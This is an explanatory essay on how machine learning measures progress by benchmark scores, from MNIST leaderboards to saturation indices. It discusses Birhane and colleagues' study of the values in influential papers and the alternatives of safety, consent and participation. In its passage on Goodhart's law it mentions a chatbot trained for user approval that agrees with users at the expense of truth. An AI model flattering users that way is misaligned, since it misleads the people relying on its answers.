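# How machine learning research came to measure progress by performance, and what measuring it by safety, consent or participation would involve

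## What benchmarks, metrics and state-of-the-art results are

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers who propose a new method usually evaluate it on a benchmark, which is a shared dataset and a scoring rule that let anyone compare systems on the same task. If the new method scores higher than earlier ones, they report an improvement, and the field tends to measure its progress by these improvements. In 2022, after studying the values in influential machine learning papers, Abeba Birhane and colleagues argued that success could instead mean systems that are safer, more consensual or more participatory. Judging that argument requires understanding what a benchmark score is, which is easiest to see with a small, old benchmark.

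### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of small grey images, each showing one handwritten digit. LeCun, Cortes and Burges built it from material that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had gathered (*The MNIST Database*). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses MNIST to illustrate the four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset in two parts, a metric and a public leaderboard.

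The learning problem is to look at an image of 28 by 28 pixels and name the digit, from 0 to 9.

The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Model builders may use the training images however they like, but the test images only for scoring. Without that division, a program could get a perfect score by storing every image with its answer, yet be useless on new handwriting. LeCun and colleagues also made sure that no writer appeared in both sets. In the source material, Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students had written the test digits, which were much harder to read. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups in both sets, which made the measurement cleaner and, very likely, the test easier.

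Each image comes with a label, the digit it is supposed to show. Researchers call these labels the "ground truth", meaning the answers that count as correct in scoring. The term fits MNIST well because people can read almost all of the digits, but it fits less well elsewhere. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the best-known image recognition benchmark, was labelled by about 49,000 paid online workers in 167 countries, according to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021). The workers looked at candidate photographs and decided whether each one showed, for example, a particular breed of dog. These labels record human judgements, and when a label is wrong, a system that identifies the picture correctly is marked wrong.

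The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. For MNIST it is accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{number of test cases}}$$

*The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research* (Deng, 2012) gave the record at the time as 27 errors in the 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 99.73%. People who work on MNIST usually quote the error rate instead, which in this case is 0.27%.

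Freiesleben and Zezulka write the error in a more general form, which covers many other metrics too:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the system, *x*ᵢ is a test image, *y*ᵢ is its label, *n* is the number of test images and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between the system's answer and the label. If the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the formula gives the error rate. The formula weights every image equally, so misreading a 7 counts the same whether the mistake would affect a bank cheque or a shopping list. Anything ℓ leaves out, such as the electricity the system used or how someone obtained the images, does not affect the score.

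### The leaderboard and the state of the art

For some years LeCun kept MNIST's leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score, on his website. A selection from it looks much like the results table in a typical machine learning paper, with one row per method and the best number in bold.

| Method | How it works, roughly | Year | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | adds up weighted pixel values | 1998 | 12.0 |
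| K-nearest neighbours | copies the label of the most similar training images | 1998 | 5.0 |
| Neural network, 2 layers | learns intermediate features from the pixels | 1998 | 4.7 |
| LeNet-5, with distorted extra training images | neural network that scans for local patterns | 1998 | 0.8 |
| Virtual support vector machine | draws boundaries between digits, using shifted copies | 2002 | 0.56 |
| Committee of 7 convolutional networks | pools the answers of 7 pattern-scanning networks | 2011 | 0.27 |
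| Committee of 35 convolutional networks | the same with 35 | 2012 | **0.23** |

In 2012 the bold figure was the "state of the art", or SOTA, though later systems have beaten it. The term means the best score reported so far on a benchmark, or the system that achieved it. "State of the art on MNIST" means only that nobody is known to have reported a lower error on those 10,000 images, under that metric, up to that date. Such a claim also depends on which results its author knows about. Deng's article appeared late in 2012 and still gave 0.27% as the record, although the 0.23% result came out the same year.

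The step from 0.27% to 0.23% is about four images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, examined whether differences this small are statistically meaningful on MNIST. An error rate near 1% on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way, so neighbouring leaderboard entries often have overlapping margins. Comparing two systems on the same images is a more sensitive test, because it counts only the images that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. By that test, a lead of four images can be statistically meaningful, but only if the winner misread no image that the loser got right.

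Yadav and Bottou also checked whether MNIST scores held up on other images. MNIST originally had 60,000 test images, but only 10,000 were released. The other 50,000 were lost, and Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from the source material. A network of 1990s design misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the lost ones. The margins of error on those two figures just touch, so that comparison alone would not settle much, but most of the other methods they tried also did worse on the lost images. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. After twenty-five years of use, the test was still a fair guide to which system was better, though it slightly overstated how good they were.

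Outperforming the state of the art has become almost a requirement for new machine learning algorithms. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call it the "iron rule" of machine learning that a new algorithm is justified largely by doing so. The rule has its roots in the common task framework, which organises research around one task, one dataset and one metric, with test data held back. The US defence research agency DARPA adopted this framework in the late 1980s.

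### Benchmarks for language models and agents

Current methods score about 99.87% on MNIST, and researchers consider it too easy to be informative. They now mostly compare large language models, which produce text in reply to almost any request, and agents, which are language models that operate software over many steps to finish a task. The benchmarks for these systems follow the same basic plan as MNIST but differ in nearly every part.

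Training and test data are no longer cleanly separated, because language models train on vast amounts of text from the web. Nobody outside the company that built a model, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say for certain whether that text included the test questions. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, likens the problem to comparing two students when one may have crammed harder for the exam. One remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test.

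Benchmarks have moved from testing a single learning problem to testing many. MMLU, for years the standard test of general knowledge, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Some organisations that track the field combine whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many of them on one scale, and the index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* draws on tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Voting theorists study how to merge many rankings into one, and the problem has no perfect solution. On popular multi-task benchmarks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.

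Marking has also become harder than it was for digit recognition, because a correct free-text answer can be worded in many ways. Artificial Analysis has a language model check whether an answer matches the reference answer. In more open-ended tests, a language model may judge quality, so the ground truth depends partly on that model's judgement, and such judges tend to favour their own output.

Benchmarks for agents score completed jobs. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it reported results on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks carried out on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI published the time beside the score as a second measure of performance.

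The same announcement refers to state-of-the-art results. A month later, on 6 October, GPT-6 Astra was third on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* at 63.13%, behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.90% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04%. The claim and the ranking can both be true, since the tests and dates differ and "the best model" means the one at the top of a particular list.

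Many of these newer benchmarks are already close to their ceiling. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where the previous model had 83.0%. Artificial Analysis now files MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, under "legacy". The broadest count comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the leading systems. They took the gap between the first and the fifth system on each benchmark, divided it by the statistical error of that gap to get a ratio *R*, and computed an index:

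$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is 1 when the top five are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at 0.7 or above, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

This does not mean that 29 tasks are solved, because the index measures how closely the top systems' scores bunch together, and they can bunch at a low score as well as near 100%. The count also depends on a modelling choice. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which widens the margins of error. Without that discount the index can only fall, and fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stay in the same band, though their order hardly changes. The safer conclusion is that a large share of well-known tests are now poor at ranking the best models. This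 is good news when the test is sound and the scores are near its ceiling, because the models have then mastered the task.

### From a score to a claim

Whether a test was a sound one is a separate matter from the score, and three terms help in talking about it.

To *operationalise* an idea is to turn it into something measurable. A researcher might operationalise "reads handwriting" as the share of MNIST test digits that a system names correctly. The field has done this with intelligence from the start. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), the proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", written for a 1956 workshop, did not define intelligence, and early researchers operationalised it as particular abilities such as reasoning, problem-solving and the use of language. What counted as intelligence then shifted as machines succeeded at tasks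 that had once seemed hard.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the concept that its users take it to measure. If nearly all the cows in an image benchmark stand on grass, a system can do well by detecting grass, so the benchmark has poor construct validity as a test of recognising cows. Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach.

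Freiesleben and Zezulka treat construct validity as a question about arguments. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and broader conclusions require more of them. An MNIST score supports a conclusion about how a system would do on more digits from the same source if the test images are numerous, independent of the system and drawn at random from that source. To conclude that the system reads handwriting, one must also assume that single, centred digits written by American census staff and students can stand in for letters, joined-up script and other people's handwriting. The score cannot justify that assumption, which is plainly too strong for MNIST.

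*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people benefit from raising it. For example, developers who train a chatbot to give answers that users approve of can end up with one that agrees with users at the expense of the truth. The strength of this tendency varies. Tests on the lost digits showed that a quarter of a century of competition over the same 10,000 MNIST images had done surprisingly little to make the ranking less reliable.

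In everyday English, "performance" is how well something does whatever people want of it. A hospital's performance might be its survival rate, its waiting times or how its staff treat the dying, and anyone who used the word for just one of these would have to explain the choice. In most machine learning papers, "performance" means the score on a benchmark, usually with no explanation of that choice. Yet people chose every part of that score. The penalty ℓ could be larger for dangerous mistakes, and a leaderboard could rank image collections by how many of the people pictured had agreed to be included. Why does "performance" mean the benchmark score, and what else could it mean?

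## How papers use "success" and "progress" to mean accuracy

The best evidence on how machine learning researchers use these words comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, in which Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues closely read a hundred influential papers to find what researchers present as good about their own work. They posted a first version in 2021 and published the final one in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

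### One hundred influential papers

The hundred papers are the most cited from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. These are the most prestigious of the field's long-running conferences, and a researcher's career depends partly on getting into them. Researchers write their submissions to win reviewers' approval, so Birhane and colleagues reasoned that the papers would show what researchers think the community values. Conference papers are also short, so writers have to choose what to emphasise. The sample covers two periods ten years apart to avoid mistaking a short-lived trend for a lasting one.

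Six researchers shared the reading. They went through the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper line by line, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences with any property that the sentence presented as desirable. This is what philosophers of science mean by a value: something that counts as good in a thing of a certain kind, as speed does in an antelope. The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, added new values as they came across them, and merged those that overlapped. They ended up with 59. The six most common were these:

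| Value | Share of papers (%) | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 96 | performance, accuracy, state of the art |
| Generalisation | 89 | working on new data or tasks, flexibility |
| Building on past work | 88 | use of classic or recent work |
| Quantitative evidence | 85 | experiments and other numerical results |
| Efficiency | 84 | needing less data, labelling, energy, memory, money or time |
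| Novelty | 77 | new methods or results |

Not one of the hundred papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

The 96% is a share of papers, so a paper with one sentence praising accuracy counts as much as one with such praise on every page. Of the 100 randomly drawn sentences in an appendix, only about a fifth have a performance label. Nearly all the researchers appealed to performance somewhere, but most of their sentences were about other things, such as how a method works or what earlier work had shown. Counting by paper makes the zeros more striking, because a single sentence about justice in any paper would have been counted.

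The team also graded how each paper justified its choice of project. 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need, 17% named one without explaining the connection, 11% explained the connection to some extent, and 4% argued for it with the rigour normally given to a technical claim. One paper discussed possible harms and one mentioned them. The other 98, including papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces, did neither. A separate tally of employers and funders showed growing ties to large technology companies.

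### From a score to a word for success

The brief argument about "success" in the discussion of performance begins with the point, familiar from MNIST, that a system is accurate only on a particular dataset and by a particular metric. In the hundred papers, researchers gave every test case equal weight without discussing that choice.

Researchers then tend to leave out the dataset and the metric. The sample sentences that Birhane and colleagues print do this to varying degrees. One team wrote that its system does as well as or better than state-of-the-art methods "on multiple challenging benchmark datasets and tasks", which at least tells the reader what kind of comparison supports the claim. Another wrote only that its method "greatly outperforms the current state of the art". A third asked why a certain combination of assumptions "results in superior performance". Readers could presumably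 find the dataset elsewhere in each paper. But the writers evidently felt they could use "outperforms" and "superior" without saying at what, which they would not have felt if several kinds of performance had been under consideration.

According to Birhane and colleagues, performance is so entrenched that researchers use "generic success terms", such as "success", "progress" and "improvement", as synonyms for performance and accuracy. The 100 printed sentences include examples that the team did not single out. In a paper on curriculum learning, which trains a system on examples in a deliberate order, the researchers reported that the strategy's "beneficial effect is most pronounced on the test set", where "beneficial" describes the effect on a score. In another paper, the researchers wrote that "Recent progress in natural language generation has raised dual-use concerns", meaning worries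 that people will misuse the technology. Since they called the development progress while worrying about it, "progress" must have meant that programs had become better at producing text.

The team argues that researchers could have used "success" to mean "increasingly safe, consensual, or participatory ML" that takes account of the communities it affects and the environment. The team makes the same point about "performance".

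This last step needs much less evidence than the one before it. "Success" has a wider meaning in English than "a higher score", and nothing in the mathematics of machine learning fixes its meaning. The habit may also have grown over time. The team trained simple text classifiers on their annotations and ran them over NeurIPS papers going back to 1987, and the estimated share of papers with performance language rose gradually. They advise caution because they had no annotated examples from some of the decades covered. Even if the trend is real, it shows only that researchers once wrote somewhat differently. The harder question of whether safety or consent could serve the purposes accuracy serves now, including giving strangers a quick way to compare two systems, remains open.

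### Generalisation and efficiency

Two of the other leading values, including generalisation, also depend on performance. In the annotated papers, a system generalises when it performs well on a range of samples, datasets, tasks or applications. Birhane and colleagues add that the researchers rarely justified which ones they chose or gave reasons to expect the same results elsewhere. In theoretical work, the term has a stricter sense, the difference between a system's error on its training data and its error on new data, but this is also based on the error rate.

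Efficiency depends on performance more loosely. When researchers call a system efficient, they usually mean that it reaches a given score with less of some resource. In one of the sample sentences, a system called EfficientNet-B7 beats the best previous accuracy with 8.4 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and runs 6.1 times faster. The saving is impressive because accuracy did not suffer. The team is mainly concerned with how people use such savings. Of the 84% of papers that value efficiency, only 15% value needing few resources, or about 13 of the hundred papers. More often, the researchers presented efficiency as a way to handle larger models or datasets with the same equipment. None offered evidence that efficiency helps communities with little computing power, or that it reduces hardware use or carbon emissions.

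This pattern has exceptions. Several of the sample sentences on efficiency come from papers on algorithms, such as a faster way to project a vector onto a geometric shape. These papers use "efficient" as the rest of computer science does, to mean that a calculation is shorter, which has little to do with accuracy and need not involve a benchmark.

### Was the synonym claim counted?

The 96% figure only weakly supports the paper's claim that success words are used as synonyms for performance. The performance category combines the labels "performance", "accuracy" and "state of the art". The annotators kept "successful", "improvement" and "progress" as separate labels, although their rule was to merge values that they found "were used synonymously or closely related". So the team counted the success words separately from performance but interpreted them as synonyms for it. They seem to have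 based the claim on their reading of the text, as experienced readers may reasonably do, but they give no figure for how often it holds.

The printed sample allows a very small check. Of the 100 sentences, four carry the label "successful" and one carries "progress". Only one of the five also has a label from the performance group. On that evidence the words look independent of each other, but the sentences themselves give a different impression:

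- One team praised a type of neural network as "particularly successful in classification problems".
- Another described a procedure as "accurate enough for successful learning".
- A third wrote of success with classifiers that resist manipulated inputs, and went on to measure the remaining gap in accuracy.
- A fourth set out to explain the success of a popular training technique.
- The fifth is the sentence about progress in language generation.

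In at least two of these five sentences, and arguably three, "success" means getting answers right. In the other two it means that a technique works or that a capability has grown. None of the five uses it to mean that anyone outside the field is better off. Five sentences are too few to prove anything about the field, but they suggest that researchers use "success" for several kinds of technical success, most often accuracy. That is slightly weaker than the published claim, but it would still leave safety, consent and participation outside the word's normal use.

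A proper count would not be difficult, since the annotations in the public dataset have been available for years. Someone could take every sentence in the dataset that contains "success" or "progress", check what the writer was counting as success, and report how often it was accuracy, speed, a mathematical guarantee or a benefit to people.

### How reliable the annotations are

Pairs of annotators worked on 40% of the papers, so that the team could check whether they agreed. They agreed 87% of the time. That sounds high, but any one sentence expresses few of the 75 values on the annotators' original list, and two people who leave most boxes empty will agree often whatever they think. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

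$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Birhane and colleagues report a kappa of 0.45 for values per paper, which they call moderate. If the 87% and the 0.45 described the same judgements, chance would have produced agreement about 76% of the time. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the thesis version of the study, gives a kappa of 0.61 and calls it substantial, but it uses a different form of the statistic. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute welcomed the study but wanted a broader test of agreement.

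The printed sentences illustrate the moderate agreement between annotators. Annotators applied the performance label to a remark that "deeper networks are harder to train", which is about performance only indirectly, if at all. They left it off a sentence announcing "state-of-the-art performance on a range of benchmarks". They labelled the curriculum sentence, which reports a beneficial effect on the test set, as "beneficence", which in research ethics means doing good to people. That was a generous reading of the paper, and if they were similarly generous elsewhere, the figures for ethical values, though low, are still too high.

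The main result probably holds despite all this. Performance is one of the easiest values to spot because writers express it in a few stock words. A method that looked only at which words a sentence contained detected it fairly well but did badly on most other values. The annotators also agreed closely on how to rank the values by frequency. The exact percentages are less certain. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites the preprint's figure for performance, which was 87%, while the final version gives 96%. The figure probably rose because the final version counts accuracy and state-of-the-art claims under the same heading.

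The choice of papers may also affect the findings. The team selected influential papers, and they say that their method aims at depth and that others would have to establish how far the findings generalise. Selecting by citations may tilt the sample towards performance, because researchers cite a system with a record score when they later have to compare their own against it. The tilt is not total, since one of the hundred papers shows that other researchers' defences against manipulated inputs gave "a False Sense of Security". As a rough check, the team ran their classifiers over all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020 and found broadly the same order of values, but most of the classifiers were so poor that the team told readers to be "highly skeptical" of this result.

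The corpus is also old, with its newest papers dating from 2019. NeurIPS began asking for a section on broader impacts in 2020 (NeurIPS, 2021), so the finding that 98% of papers mention no possible harm describes a period before anyone had to mention one. The requirement does not guarantee much thought. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the researchers answered the question about societal impacts in one line, saying they believed there were no direct ones.

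### Larger and later samples

A much larger study gives stronger evidence of the emphasis on performance. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) classified 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 venues and 32 subfields. They reduced the values to ten, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, and listed words that signal each value. They then tested the lists with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses sentences or flags the wrong ones. The lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88, and beat language models given a few examples on at least half of the values.

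Researchers in computer vision and other AI subfields stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, while those in computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. Performance is thus prominent well beyond machine learning and the few papers that become famous. Researchers in interdisciplinary fields, such as computational biology and human-computer interaction, wrote more about openness and less about novelty, efficiency and simplicity. Between 2013 and 2022, seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts. AI researchers seem to have become more explicit about most of the merits they claim for their work, so a rise in any one value would be weak evidence that it had displaced the others.

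The study does not address the synonym claim, because a word list can pick out sentences that appeal to performance but cannot show what a writer meant by "success". The ten categories are also too broad for the alternatives that interest Birhane and colleagues. One covers fairness, bias, privacy and ethics together, another covers all societal implications, and neither consent nor participation has its own. Writers also have the least room for qualifications in an abstract, so a team that spent a page on the harms of its system might not mention them there.

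In *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) looked for the same ten values in a different part of the paper, the introduction, in 81,178 papers from 11 computer science communities. They turned each introduction into a profile of how often it appealed to each value and compared the profiles. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix, introductions from the other communities scored 0.88 on average against machine learning, and 0.97 against natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling human language. Profiles of this kind tend to look alike, so the scores overstate the resemblance, and Bhatt and colleagues point out that computer science papers may not differ much in framing to begin with. Still, the scores count against the idea that machine learning researchers have an unusual set of values.

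There is little evidence about papers published after 2022. The closest thing to a repeat of the central study is in *The Robots are Here* (2023), which reviews work on language models in computing education and compares the motivations in that work with the values in the central study. Researchers in that field often praised the models' "impressive" or "human-level" performance, but mainly to show that their own topic was timely. They were building on performance that others had achieved and did not propose to raise it. They also usually used "performance" to mean things like a model's ability to solve students' exercises, whereas machine learning researchers would usually mean a score on a known benchmark. Education is a different field with different aims, so this is weak evidence of what machine learning researchers were writing in the same year. Nobody seems to have repeated the hand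 annotation on NeurIPS or ICML papers from the years since language models took over much of the field, and the papers in the central study are now at least seven years old.

### Is it only a way of writing?

A researcher might answer that reporting a score is a convention. Papers normally include a table of results, and including one doesn't mean that nothing else matters, just as a chemist who reports the yield of a reaction isn't saying that yield is the purpose of chemistry.

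A good deal of evidence supports this reply. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed ten senior researchers who write for more than one field and asked them to go through different versions of the same paper. Nine said that moving a paper to another community meant presenting its contributions differently. One said that writing a paper a certain way makes it far more likely to be accepted "with the same results". Two described NLP, machine learning and computer vision as communities that want numbers. If researchers can change the values a paper seems to express by rewriting its introduction, the introduction is a poor guide to their own values.

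Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Many saw positive social change as a goal of progress in their field, especially those in the early and middle parts of their careers. Participants often regarded raising benchmark scores as low-status work, good for a graduate student's career but not what they hoped to spend their own time on. One said, "I don't want to just push numbers, you know." Nearly all found benchmarks increasingly insufficient, though many still thought them necessary.

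Surveys suggest that researchers also misjudge what their colleagues believe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked 327 active NLP researchers for their views on disputed issues and for a guess at how many of their colleagues would agree. The respondents greatly overestimated their community's belief in the usefulness of benchmarks. They were only about 5% of the people eligible, and Americans were heavily overrepresented, so the result may not hold for the whole field. If it does, it would explain how a convention can outlive the belief behind it. Writers would lead with the score because they think other researchers want it. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2023) adds that NLP practitioners tend to see more progress on a task when they think its benchmarks are valid, so they don't judge progress by the score alone. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues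 (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers because a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and may not speak for the rest.

The hundred papers don't show that machine learning researchers care only about accuracy, but the study by Birhane's team doesn't depend on that conclusion. It concerns the values in published work, and a convention is one of the ordinary ways a community settles which values its published work will reflect. The remaining objection is that the convention is harmless because everyone knows how to read it.

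Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, argues that a team whose system reaches 90% accuracy has to say what that number means, perhaps that the system beats its rivals, or that using it would help with some social problem. Kou calls the second kind a social claim and argues that such claims, more than the numbers, persuade people to use a system. One kind of claim can hold up better than the other. In one of Kou's invented cases, a team reports that its misinformation detector is 95% accurate and will reduce the workload of human moderators. Another team repeats the work and gets only 85%. The accuracy claim is now in doubt, but the detector may still save moderators time, though less than promised. The word "success" could describe either result, and a reader who saw only that word could not tell whether the team had achieved high accuracy or reduced the moderators' workload.

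Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, consider the objection that experienced readers already discount the social claims in papers because they have seen many systems fail. They reply that funders and people without that experience also read these claims. To show the gap between claim and outcome, they contrast a paper that described face recognition as "closely approaching human-level performance" with the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error. They leave it to later work to trace any path from the paper's wording to such an arrest, so the harm done by the wording remains a plausible conjecture. They also argue that removing the social claims would not solve the problem, because readers would still assume that a published advance is useful for something.

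The convention also puts a greater burden on writers who use other measures. Gururaja's interviewees described benchmark improvements as the only results that need no further justification to reviewers. A researcher who uses "success" to mean that the people in the dataset agreed to be there, or that the system caused fewer accidents, has to explain the choice of measure and persuade reviewers that it counts, while one who means a higher score does not.

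## What a top score shows and what it leaves out

A system's score is an average over test cases that somebody collected, usually for a version of the system that somebody picked. Changing the averaging method, the test cases or the version can change which system comes first. Researchers can nevertheless publish a higher score without explaining it, because it looks like a plain fact about their system.

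### Averages and weights

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The groups might be speakers with two different accents, or patients at two hospitals. Two models take the test:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 900 cases | 855 right (95%) | 828 right (92%) |
| Group B, 100 cases | 60 right (60%) | 85 right (85%) |
| All 1,000 cases | **91.5%** | 91.3% |
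| Average of the two groups | 77.5% | **88.5%** |
| Worse-served group | 60% | **85%** |

By ordinary accuracy, model 1 is the state of the art. By either of the other two measures, model 2 wins easily. All three measures have the same form:

$$\text{score} = w_A a_A + w_B a_B, \qquad w_A + w_B = 1$$

Here *a* is a model's accuracy on a group and *w* is the weight of that group. Ordinary accuracy counts every case equally, so it weights the groups by their shares of the test set, 0.9 and 0.1. The average of the two groups sets both weights to 0.5, and the last measure puts all the weight on whichever group the model is less accurate on. The ranking also depends on the mix of cases. Model 2 takes the lead once group B's weight passes 3/28, or about 10.7%, so it would have won if 108 of the 1,000 test cases had come from group B instead of 100.

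Model 1 leads overall by two cases. The models disagree on at least 52 cases (27 in group A and 25 in group B), so a net lead of two is probably due to chance. The gap of 25 cases in group B is so large that it is almost certainly real, but ranking the models by overall accuracy hides it.

Equal weighting is sometimes the right choice. If the test has the same mix of cases as the system will handle in use, and every mistake is equally serious, accuracy estimates how often the system will be right, which may be all a parcel-sorting company needs to know. Scoring by the worse-served group uses the fewest cases, so it is the noisiest of the three options, and someone first has to record which group each case belongs to. But each option needs a reason, and Birhane's team found that researchers weighted cases equally without giving one.

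Real test sets also contain over-represented groups like group A. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. A model that knows little about the rest of the world loses few marks on such a test. The paper also cites experiments in which averaging over an uneven mix of topics hid weaknesses on the rarer ones.

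### Costs that rankings ignore

A reweighted score still depends only on right and wrong answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, look at what a ranking leaves out altogether. They borrow economists' idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, and treat both leaderboards and practitioners, the people who build things with models, as consumers of models. If leaderboards served practitioners perfectly, a model would have the same utility for both.

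Leaderboards and practitioners value models differently. On a leaderboard, a model's value depends only on its rank, so a gain in accuracy that doesn't move it past a rival is worth nothing. A practitioner benefits from any gain, and also cares about the model's size, speed and energy use, and how it handles unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple methods reach 78% and 81% and a large neural network reaches 92%. Some people would be happiest with a small model at about 85%, but it wouldn't take first place. A model can even lead a ranking and be useless to most practitioners. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, held several records when most researchers could neither reproduce it nor get permission to use it.

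The argument is about leaderboards, and people still build models that are cheap to run. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves mention DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitates and keeps 97% of its language ability. People built it because lower running costs are valuable regardless of how models are ranked. Some organizations that publish scores also report costs, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

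Since practitioners want different things, no single ranking can suit them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require figures for size, speed and energy use, and let each reader choose the weights and re-rank the models. They also propose including accuracy on the worst-served group, which would have shown model 1's weakness in the example above. This approach works well for properties that are already measured, such as model size. Before readers could weight the consent of the people in a dataset, someone would have to work out how to measure it.

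### What the questions test

Even a well-weighted score measures performance only on the questions asked. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined two benchmarks that researchers had come to treat as tests of general ability: ImageNet for vision, and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, for language understanding. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a finite dataset can't represent vision or language in general, much as the museum can't hold the world.

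Raji and colleagues argue that the common task framework grew up around narrow practical jobs, such as transcribing speech, where anyone could check whether the test resembled the job. "Language understanding" isn't a job of that kind, so there is nothing definite to check the test against. They found that the makers of these benchmarks had collected whatever tasks they had to hand, whereas they would expect the tasks in a test of general ability to be chosen using some theory of that ability. They also cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint about an older set of shared datasets, that machine learning researchers had competed for years to classify irises and mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

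Raji and colleagues don't deny that such benchmarks are useful, and they don't need to, because a sample can be informative without being complete, as an opinion poll is. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that even a decade of competition over the same popular test sets had led to little or no overfitting, which counts in the benchmarks' favour. But polls work because pollsters take care over whom they ask, and Raji and colleagues complain that benchmarks aren't assembled with that care.

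The best evidence on how carefully people build benchmarks for language models comes from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they recorded the ability it was meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims.

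| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability to be measured | 78.2 |
| Some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4 |
| A comparison with human scores | 32.4 |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models | 16.0 |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10 |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. About 59% of all the benchmarks either defined a disputed concept or gave no definition.

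One of their examples shows how a reasonable-looking source of questions can mislead. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME questions would therefore not reveal that language models struggle with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Its makers present it as a probe of informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a single score can't separate the three. When other researchers wrote new problems in the same style, scores dropped significantly, which suggests that some of the originals were in the models' training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable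 with calling the same score a measure of logical reasoning.

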